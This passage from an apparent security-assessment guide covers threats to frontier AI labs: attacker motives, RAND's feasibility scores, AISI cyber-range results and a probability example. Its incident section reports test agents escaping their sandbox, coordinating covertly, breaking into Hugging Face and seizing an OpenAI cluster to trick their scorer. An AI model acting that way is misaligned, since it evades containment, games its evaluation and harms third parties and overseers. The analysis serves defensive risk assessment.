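| State | To catch up in AI, or to gain a military advantage | To weaken a rival's AI, weapons or infrastructure | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation |
| Insider | Recruitment by a foreign service, ideology | Recruitment, ideology, a grievance, personal power | Prosecution, civil claims |
| Criminal group | Money | Very little profit in it | Better returns from theft or ransom |
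| Terrorist group | Less clear | To damage military systems or spread its message | Military retaliation, prosecution |

Criminals have the clearest preference among attackers, because a gang can sell stolen data or demand a ransom but would struggle to earn anything by making a model slightly worse. Banerjee and Aarne consider one exception, in which a gang buys certain shares and then biases a model in their favour. They think this is unlikely to pay, because the gang couldn't predict how traders would use the model and regulators watch for unusual trades. Ransom also gives criminals a motive to attack availability, so an assessor shouldn't rule out such attacks.

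Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attack a model's integrity, and they rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely. These ratings are judgements rather than measured rates. The rating for terrorists looks too high, because a group would have to choose poisoning a public dataset, with an uncertain result, over methods it already knows.

Deterrence also depends on the attacker expecting to be caught. If all the technicians at the leased site share one password, the lab can't show which of them copied a checkpoint, and the threat of prosecution is a much weaker deterrent. US law also has a gap. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether it covers an employee who corrupts a model using access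 the company gave them.

### What AI adds to an attacker

RAND defined its levels by people, time and money, and AI can replace some of the people and save much of the time. The best public evidence of this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack without human help.

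AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A harder range, Zero Energy, followed. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

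| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | First model to complete it |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | The same newer version | Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs, median 42.6 hours and $429 |
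| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs, median 15.4 hours and $168 |

The May figures come from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The December results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the times and costs are in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

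Zero Energy is a better test than The Last Ones because AISI didn't plant a route for the models to find. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, which is roughly what a frontier lab is. The network has separately administered parts for the office, system management and research, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models had to win administrative control of the research part, and they did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

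A richer attacker can also get more from the same model, although with steeply diminishing returns. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper that compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used on an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

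AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

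### What the ranges lack

The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy adds automated protection on its machines, but nobody watches the alerts or responds to them. RAND expects some incident response even at SL1, its lowest level, so Zero Energy falls below SL1 in this respect, even though AISI calls it hardened.

AISI lists other differences. It had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and also one of Windows' stronger protections, because that protection didn't work well in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, though they still had no login details. AISI described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur,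 *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

Some of the differences make the real world easier for an attacker. Zero Energy had no old, forgotten machines and no employees who click on malicious links, and the example lab has both. The NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI also regards its results as a minimum, because the model might do better with improved supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding it.

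Two other tests are relevant to defended networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber skills, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its success rate on tasks that involve evading detection was 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The consultancy Booz Allen tried several models against a network with security logs and intrusion sensors. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, only Claude Mythos reached the end without supporting software. Together, the tests show models getting much better at breaking in but give little sign that they are getting better at staying unnoticed, which is the most important finding for a lab with a good security team.

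### Whether to move an attacker up a level

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would fit easily within OC1's limits of several days and $1,000, but this does not by itself show that every amateur now has the capacity of a professional gang.

Rating an attacker higher is legitimate in principle, because RAND defines each level by comparison with what a certain group of people could do. If an amateur's software does the work of ten professionals, the operation belongs in OC3, however little it cost. But the amateur would also need a model without its safeguards, a way into the network and some means of avoiding the security team. AISI's test either supplied these or removed the need for them. An OC3 group also has months to work and infrastructure that no model provides.

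The safeguards may be the least durable of these obstacles, because anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, which got about as far. A run with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. AISI doesn't know whether the gap will last, and its July result doesn't establish whether open models will match the large jumps of 2026. Still, if the example lab reviews its threat model once a year, it should assume that poorly funded attackers will have something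 like today's best closed models, without safeguards, before the next review.

A reasonable compromise is to move OC1 and OC2 attackers up one level for unmonitored routes that run entirely over the network. The ranges are good evidence for those routes but not for bribing a technician or walking out with a disk, so the ratings for those attacks should stay where they are. States already employ skilled people, so AI will probably help them mainly by letting them attack more targets at once. That could matter to the example lab if states have so far considered it too low a priority to attack.

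The NCSC says the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But it advises organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. By that standard, RAND's 2024 judgements about what each level of attacker can do also need checking.

### The lab's own model as an insider

The example lab's own AI agents already count as insiders, so the assessor can start them at OC3. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model that has picked up goals its developers didn't intend and tampers with its successor's training to pass them on. They think this, like a general hidden loyalty, is probably still beyond current models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models have already attacked outside companies' systems during tests,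 although an agent that oversteps while pursuing an assigned task isn't necessarily pursuing goals of its own. Labs are starting to measure the risk. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own measurement, and a relative improvement doesn't show that the level is safe. The threat of prison can't deter a model, but a lab can restrict an agent more tightly than it could an employee. The example lab could give each agent its own account, record everything it does, and let it propose changes to training code or data without being able to approve them.

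## Estimating whether an attack would succeed

Putting an attacker in OC3 doesn't settle whether it could steal a checkpoint from the example lab. A criminal group with a million dollars might fail to break into a well-run storage system, while a technician with no budget might carry out a disk in his bag. The assessor therefore needs an estimate for each combination of attacker and technique. The fullest public set of estimates is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gives 190 scores, one for each of the 38 vectors on the 2024 list at each of the five attacker levels.

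### How RAND reached its scores

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in national security, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

The experts first estimated how feasible the attacks were for each level of attacker. RAND then showed them draft scores and asked what they would change. Finally, it held workshops where the experts could question each other's reasoning in person.

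Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. This made good use of their time, but an expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or may have known nothing about the technique. The table has a single number for each vector and attacker, so a reader can't tell a score that many experts argued over from one that few of them considered.

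Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND couldn't calculate a mean and used a rounded "center of mass" of their opinions. Suppose three experts score an attack 2, 3 and 3, a fourth gives a range of 2 to 4, and a fifth says it depends on how many contractors the company has. A score of 3 is a fair summary. But if five experts say 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the center is also 3, although only one of them gave that score.

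RAND disregarded opinions that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that criminal groups can't carry out an attack when several have done so. This is sensible, but it mostly filters out opinions that underestimate attackers, because a lack of public cases doesn't show that a group can't carry out an attack.

### Some of the scores

A score of 1 means an attack has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent.

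| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff into helping) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that the company hasn't updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a wrong setting or an unenforced policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
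| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading stray signals from equipment) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

According to RAND, an amateur who tries to trick an average company's staff has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of succeeding. No OC1 score is higher than 3, and 28 of the 38 scores are 1. At OC5, 20 of the 38 scores are 5.

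Scores usually rise from left to right, but the score for wrong settings stops at 3 even for the strongest states. This is probably because attackers can't create a mistake that the victim hasn't made, whatever their budget.

Nine vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text has eight. RAND calls these attacks "likely infeasible" for the three weaker attacker levels, and its security levels don't have to defend against attacks that score 1 for the matching attacker. RAND is using "infeasible" loosely, because a score of 1 could mean a one-in-six chance of success, which is a lot when the weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

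RAND also warns that each score is for a single operation, so the chance that somebody succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, which would still score 1, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 64 per cent.

### Why a score isn't the odds against a particular lab

RAND's scores are for an arbitrary attacker at each level targeting an average technology company with SL1 defences. If a technique is meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company also has that defence.

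An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more attacks have to follow. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count. The score of 5 for social engineering at OC3 therefore means a high chance of progress, and the chance of stealing the weights could be far lower.

The scores also account for the attacker's willingness, so a low score doesn't always mean that the attacker lacks the ability. Military takeover, for example, scores only 2 at OC5, probably because the strongest states would be reluctant to attempt it.

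For each technique, RAND scored whichever type of attacker in a level was best at it. This matters most for OC3, which includes both insiders and criminal groups. Reading the OC3 column as a description of one attacker wrongly combines the skills of ten professional hackers with the access of company employees.

The general score for less secure copies is 5 at OC4, but whether this attack would work at the example lab depends first on whether that lab has a forgotten checkpoint on a spare disk. If a search last week found the disk and destroyed it, and there are no others, the attack can't work. If the disk is still there, the chance depends on who can reach it and whether the researcher encrypted it.

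The 60 per cent would still be a reasonable starting guess for someone who knew nothing else about the bakery. RAND's scores can likewise be a starting guess for an average technology company. They fit a frontier lab less well, and it isn't obvious whether to adjust them up or down. The lab may have much better defences than SL1, but it also makes many copies of a very valuable file, and its staff need to work with them.

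Multiplying these scores along an attack path doesn't give the odds of theft, because some scores already allow for earlier steps. For example, expanding illegitimate access, which means using one foothold to get better permissions, scores 5 at OC3. When scoring it, the experts were supposed to consider whether the attacker could carry out any other attacks that had to come first. Multiplying this score by the one for social engineering could double-count the difficulty of getting the first login.

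The scores are also from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific ones. An assessor should check the scores for those seven first.

RAND thinks the scores may be too low overall, partly because attackers have techniques that outside experts don't know about. Experts can also overestimate how feasible an attack is. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, looked at attacks meant to hide objects from the US Defense Department's AI systems. The academic literature suggested that most of these systems were in constant danger, but many of the attacks needed too much knowledge or relied on impractical methods. This shows that a technique can look alarming in published research and still be hard to use, but it doesn't show that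 RAND's scores are too high, because those systems are very different from a training cluster.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts gave fairly similar answers about ordinary digital attacks (running unauthorised code, stealing logins, and breaking or bypassing the access control system). Their answers varied a lot for physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence, and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. RAND notes that these attacks fall outside digital security, get less attention from academics or are available to fewer attackers.

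The experts disagreed most about side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale. The disagreement over zero-days is surprising because the experts mostly agreed about the other attacks that involve running unauthorised code. Few people outside the strongest intelligence agencies can know how many unused software flaws those agencies have.

Views were also much closer on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5. This is awkward for a lab that worries mainly about states, because there is the least agreement on the columns it most needs.

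For AI-specific attacks, such as extracting weights through a model's answers, most of the experts agreed that nobody could be confident. Another round of interviews probably won't resolve this shared uncertainty, so the lab needs experiments. If two experts disagree about wiretaps, however, it is worth asking both for their reasons, because one may have seen something the other hasn't.

The experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve a lot of effort. But human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion, was one of the categories where their estimates of success varied most. An assessor can therefore cite the study with some confidence for the claim that a lab needs an insider-threat programme, but with much less for the claim that a criminal group's bribe has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding.

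### The 2026 method

For their report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Two weeks before a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, participants received worksheets for rating attacks and defences. Ten attended the two-day workshop and ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, partly to understand the reasons for their ratings.

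The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each attack was feasible and whether a defence could reduce it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. Yes-or-no answers are quick to give and easy to count, but they measure something different from the 2024 scores.

Suppose all 20 experts think an attack has a 55 per cent chance of success, and each says yes to anything above 50 per cent. Everyone says yes, so the attack gets a 5. If they all lower their estimate to 45 per cent, everyone says no and it gets a 1. A drop of ten percentage points has moved the score from one end of the scale to the other. A score of 3 might mean that half the experts are certain the attack would work and half are certain it wouldn't.

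Subtracting a 2024 score from a 2026 one therefore doesn't show whether an attack has become easier. In 2024, attacking a company through code it builds into its own software scored 1 at OC1. In 2026, software supply chain attacks scored highly at every level, including OC1. Attacks on open-source software may have become easier, but the asset, the experts and the form of the question also changed, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only one participant under supply chain attacks.

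The 2026 results are also harder to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but the published Appendix D is about dividing secrets into compartments.

The newer method does have the advantage of considering the attacker and the defence together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calculated "gap scores" by comparing experts' ratings of an attacker's capability with their ratings of the defences' strength. In a simple version, an attack that scores 4 against a defence that scores 2 leaves a gap of 2, so the proposed security level is probably too weak. An attack that scores 2 against a defence that scores 5 leaves a gap of minus 3, so the level may be stricter than necessary. The researchers used the results to adjust their security levels.

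These gaps are useful for finding where a set of defences looks unbalanced, but they aren't probabilities. A gap of zero could mean that the attack and the defence are both weak or both strong, and the lab isn't necessarily safe in either case.

Expert advice also depends on who is on the panel. In the 2026 study, some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals, were necessary or worth the money. People from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. A panel of fifteen from the first group and five from the second could therefore give different advice from a panel with the numbers reversed, even with the same evidence.

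People also disagreed about security measures that make research slower or less pleasant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that both sides mostly accepted the need for security and the burden it puts on research, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth that burden. A better estimate of the chance of theft wouldn't fully settle that question, so an assessor should keep it separate from the estimate.

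### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the assessor is estimating the chance that a particular criminal group steals a checkpoint from the example lab within a year. On one attack path, the group has to get a working login, reach the storage zone and send the file out. The assessor can't decide whether each step deserves a 2, a 3 or a 4 on RAND's scale, so gives each one a range of 20 to 80 per cent. These percentages are invented, and each is the chance of completing a step once the group has completed the earlier ones.

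The group needs all three steps to succeed, so the assessor multiplies their probabilities. At the low end, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. At the high end, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51 per cent.

Now suppose there are ten such paths, each succeeding or failing independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that all ten fail. At the low end this is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 8 per cent. At the high end it is 1 − 0.488¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. This range accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it is so wide that it would hardly help anyone decide what to do.

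The range narrows if all ten paths have to pass the same final control, such as one system that checks everything leaving storage. Each path then has two steps of its own, with a combined chance of success of 4 to 64 per cent. The chance that at least one path reaches the control ranges from about 34 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Multiplying by the 20 to 80 per cent chance that the control fails gives an overall chance of about 7 to 80 per cent.

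Then someone inspects the control and finds that it fails only 20 per cent of the time. The low figure stays at about 7 per cent, because the assessor had already assumed a 20 per cent failure rate in calculating it, but the high figure drops to 20 per cent.

| Situation | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| One path with three steps | 0.8% | 51% |
| Ten independent paths | 8% | 99.9% |
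| Ten paths that share a final control | 7% | 80% |
| The same, after inspection shows that the control fails 20% of the time | 7% | 20% |

Inspecting a step that belongs to only one path helps much less. If the assessor rules out one of the ten paths completely but leaves the control uninspected, the low end of the range falls from 7 to about 6 per cent and the high end stays at about 80 per cent. It therefore makes sense to look first for controls that many paths share.

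But this holds only if every path actually passes through the shared control, and not just on the diagram. Suppose one of the ten paths is the technician with a disk in his bag, who never sends anything through the checking system. His path has three steps, each with a 20 to 80 per cent chance of success. The lab's overall range is then about 7 to 61 per cent. The upper figure has tripled because of this one path, even though the control still fails only 20 per cent of the time on the other nine.

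### What the example takes for granted

The biggest assumption is that the paths succeed or fail independently. At a real lab, the ten paths probably share weaknesses, such as a common administrator, login system or overworked security team. In the extreme case, either all ten work or none do, depending on one hidden fact. Ten paths then give an attacker no better chance than one, and the range returns to 0.8–51 per cent, down from 8–99.9 per cent.

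Dependence within a path has the opposite effect. If one stolen administrator's password gets the group through all three steps, the second and third steps are no longer obstacles. The path's chance of success is then 20 to 80 per cent, so the lowest estimate rises from 0.8 to 20 per cent. An assessor who multiplies the steps as if they were independent could underestimate that chance by a factor of 25.

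The inspection result is also ambiguous, because "fails 20 per cent of the time" can mean several things. The calculation treats it as a 20 per cent chance that the control is broken for the whole operation and lets everything through. The control might instead miss one transfer in five at random, in which case each path has a separate chance of getting past it and the range would be about 8 to 75 per cent. Or it might always miss one kind of transfer, such as files split into small pieces, and a thief who knew this would get through every time. A test that blocked 80 of 100 trial transfers is consistent with all three, so the assessor needs to know which 20 got out and why.

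The example also has the group trying all ten paths. In practice, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm and end the operation, which would lower the total. The group might also learn from the failure, which would raise it. The assessor may also have missed an eleventh path.

The ends of each range are extreme cases, in which every step is as hard or as easy as the assessor thinks possible. The truth probably lies between them, but simply taking the middle would be a mistake. If every step has a 50 per cent chance of success, ten independent three-step paths give a 74 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. That figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends on 30 guesses and an assumption of independence that is probably false.

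### Numbers, ratings and conditional statements

An assessor should give a number when they have measured something relevant and can say exactly what the number refers to. Suppose the example lab sends a fake phishing email to the 200 employees who can read the weights, and 12 of them (6 per cent) type in their passwords. If an attacker sends a similar email to 30 of these people, and they respond independently, the chance of getting at least one password is about 84 per cent. A real attacker's email might be more convincing than the test, and getting a password isn't the same as getting the weights, but the lab knows where the figure came from and can repeat the test. If the assessor has a range, the report should give the whole range.

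Ratings such as low, medium and high suit an earlier stage, when the assessor is more confident about the order of the threats than about their size. For example, an OC3 attacker is more likely to make progress by tricking staff, which RAND scores 5, than by reading stray signals from a server, which it scores 1. New evidence seems very unlikely to reverse that order at an ordinary company, so a security team can use it to decide which problem to examine first.

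Ratings are harder to combine than probabilities. If "medium" means 40 to 60 per cent, a path with three medium steps has only about a 6 to 22 per cent chance of success, assuming that the steps are independent. A reader who sees three mediums in a row could conclude that the whole path is medium too, and if nobody has defined "medium", the reader can't check that conclusion by calculation. Multiplying the scores doesn't help, because a product such as 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 has no defined meaning.

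A conditional statement is best when the answer depends on a fact the assessor hasn't been able to check. "If the control works as described, a stolen login isn't enough to take a checkpoint" is a claim about the design, which the assessor may be able to defend from documents alone, without claiming that the lab has installed the control properly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use this form for their whole framework. They describe the protection a lab would probably need to defend a given insight against a given attacker, and leave the lab to decide which insights deserve it.

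The assessor should also say what follows if the condition is false. Suppose the chance of theft is 2 per cent if the control works and 60 per cent if it doesn't. An assessor who is 70 per cent sure that the control works can combine these figures as 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 60, which gives about 19 per cent. This is reasonable if the 70 per cent comes from tests of similar controls. If it is a guess, the assessor should report both figures separately and say which fact decides between them, because a reader who sees only "19 per cent" can't tell that one inspection could change the estimate so much.

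Conditional statements can mislead too. People tend to remember the conclusion and forget the "if", particularly when the statement moves from a technical report to a board slide. A condition can also be so demanding that the claim is worthless, as in "if all staff follow the rules at all times". A condition is useful if somebody could check it and might find it false.

Most assessments need more than one of these forms. At the example lab, the assessor might rate all the paths first, give a number for the phishing test, and use a conditional statement for the control on outgoing data. That statement could read: "If the 10-megabit limit covers every network route out of storage, and a stolen login can't switch it off, copying a full checkpoint would take at least 18 days." The statement doesn't cover the technician's disk, so that path needs a separate one.

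## What public incidents and company disclosures show

Only a person with access can test whether the example lab's control on outgoing data works. An assessor outside a real lab has to start with public sources: court records, incident reports, news stories and the safety documents that labs publish. For each incident, the assessor needs to know what the intruder reached, how long the intrusion went unnoticed, who made it public and what is still missing from the account.

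### An engineer's notes at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into one machine. In May 2022 he began uploading notes containing confidential text and screenshots to a personal account. While still working at Google, he accepted a job the following month as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up and later founded his own company in China.

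According to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, Google first noticed Ding's uploads in early December 2023, about a year and a half after they began, when its security staff found 66 files. An investigator called Ding, who denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and Google closed the case. By then he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Google found the remaining uploads only after someone outside the company told it, three weeks later, that Ding had been pitching to investors in Beijing.

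Each day, Google's logs recorded about 3 trillion data points on employee activity, and another tool recorded 6 million uploads and downloads. At that volume, a filter that wrongly flagged one transfer in 10,000 would produce 600 false alarms a day. Ding's copying method also removed the labels that Google's software looked for. An intern swiped Ding's badge at the California office while Ding was in China, and Google didn't notice that his badge and laptop were on different continents.

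In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September he was sentenced to 12 months minus one day. The judge said the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*,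 2026).

It still isn't clear whether anyone benefited from the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded them, and an expert for the defence found it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. The case is good evidence that an ordinary engineer could keep taking algorithmic insights from a company with a large security team for a year and a half. It is much weaker evidence that an engineer could steal weights, because the trade secrets concerned chips, networking and the software that coordinates them, which can be described in notes, while a checkpoint is too large to copy that way.

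### A staff forum, a supplier and two leaked models

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023. The intruder took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It kept the incident from the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and didn't tell the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The report left open how long the intruder had access and how OpenAI had reached that belief.

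OpenAI's reasoning matters more to an assessor now than the break-in itself. A company that loses only its own research ideas, rather than customers' data, may have nobody outside it needs to notify, so such thefts are probably among the least likely to become public.

OpenAI used software from a contractor, Mixpanel, to measure how people used the website for its developer platform. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel learned that an attacker had copied a dataset, and OpenAI told the public on 26 November. The data included developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said the attacker hadn't obtained passwords, keys or the contents of anyone's requests, and it stopped using Mixpanel. A list of developers' addresses would help someone write convincing phishing emails, but stealing a checkpoint would take much more than that. OpenAI also promised to review its other suppliers,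 but outsiders can't see what the review found.

Model weights have also leaked. In 2024 RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked irretrievably, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Both developers had given out copies, so these leaks are weak evidence about models that never leave a lab's own servers, but strong evidence about labs that let customers run the weights on their own premises, since each customer's staff then become insiders.

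### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own AI agents.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents in the test could still reach a shared service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. They used this service to leave notes for one another and then to reach the internet themselves. They found other people's login details exposed online and used them, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to break into Hugging Face's systems.

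Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the production worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal systems. They also attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters.

The package service reached both OpenAI's test machines and the internet. The boundary between them would still have looked sound on a diagram of OpenAI's systems, because no direct connection crossed it. One of the technical report's headings still describes the tests as taking place "in a secure environment". That is a fair description of what OpenAI intended, but an assessor can conclude little from such a phrase about whether the environment was actually secure.

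OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response didn't grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to the same kind of test | The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
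| 5 July | Signs that someone had gained administrator control of the package service | Staff shut it down and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI did both, but the two failures need different remedies. Better sensors would help with signs that nobody noticed. On 27 June, the sensor worked and people looked at the right thing but misjudged it, so another sensor wouldn't have changed their decision.

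OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face partly by exchanging information with the company. On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own systems were broken into.

### What the investigators could look at

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and gave them a level of access that few companies have given outsiders after a security failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts that included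 the agents' raw reasoning.

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. News reports had mostly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents already had a way to produce answers. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer OpenAI actually used didn't make the check the agents had anticipated, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores. An assessor who rates attackers by what they stand to gain would have given these agents a very low rating.

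However, OpenAI asked for the investigation to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). All four rows of the table above fall outside those dates. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the decision not to stop the test on 27 June, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded.

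Forlini also points out that OpenAI didn't publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that its report contains almost no technical evidence, whereas Hugging Face's includes code and system records. An assessor should compare the two reports, because the victim and the company responsible have different reasons to leave things out.

### How long it took to find out

| Incident | From first access to discovery | From discovery to the public | Who told the public |
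|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | About 19 months for the full extent | About ten weeks | US prosecutors |
| OpenAI's staff forum | Unknown | At least 15 months | Unnamed sources, through a newspaper |
| Mixpanel | Not given in OpenAI's notice | 17 days | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | Nine days for OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in | One day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The Hugging Face row looks the best, but at 1 gigabit a second, an attacker could send out all twenty of the example lab's checkpoints in less than four of the nine days. The nine days are also counted from the break-in at Hugging Face, although an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission 55 days before OpenAI made the connection.

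The agents and Ding were also unusually conspicuous. The agents were so active that they crashed the package service, and Ding advertised his experience at Google on stage in Beijing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, though not quite as blatantly. A thief who didn't pitch to investors or crash a service might still be operating undetected.

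### What the labs say about their own security

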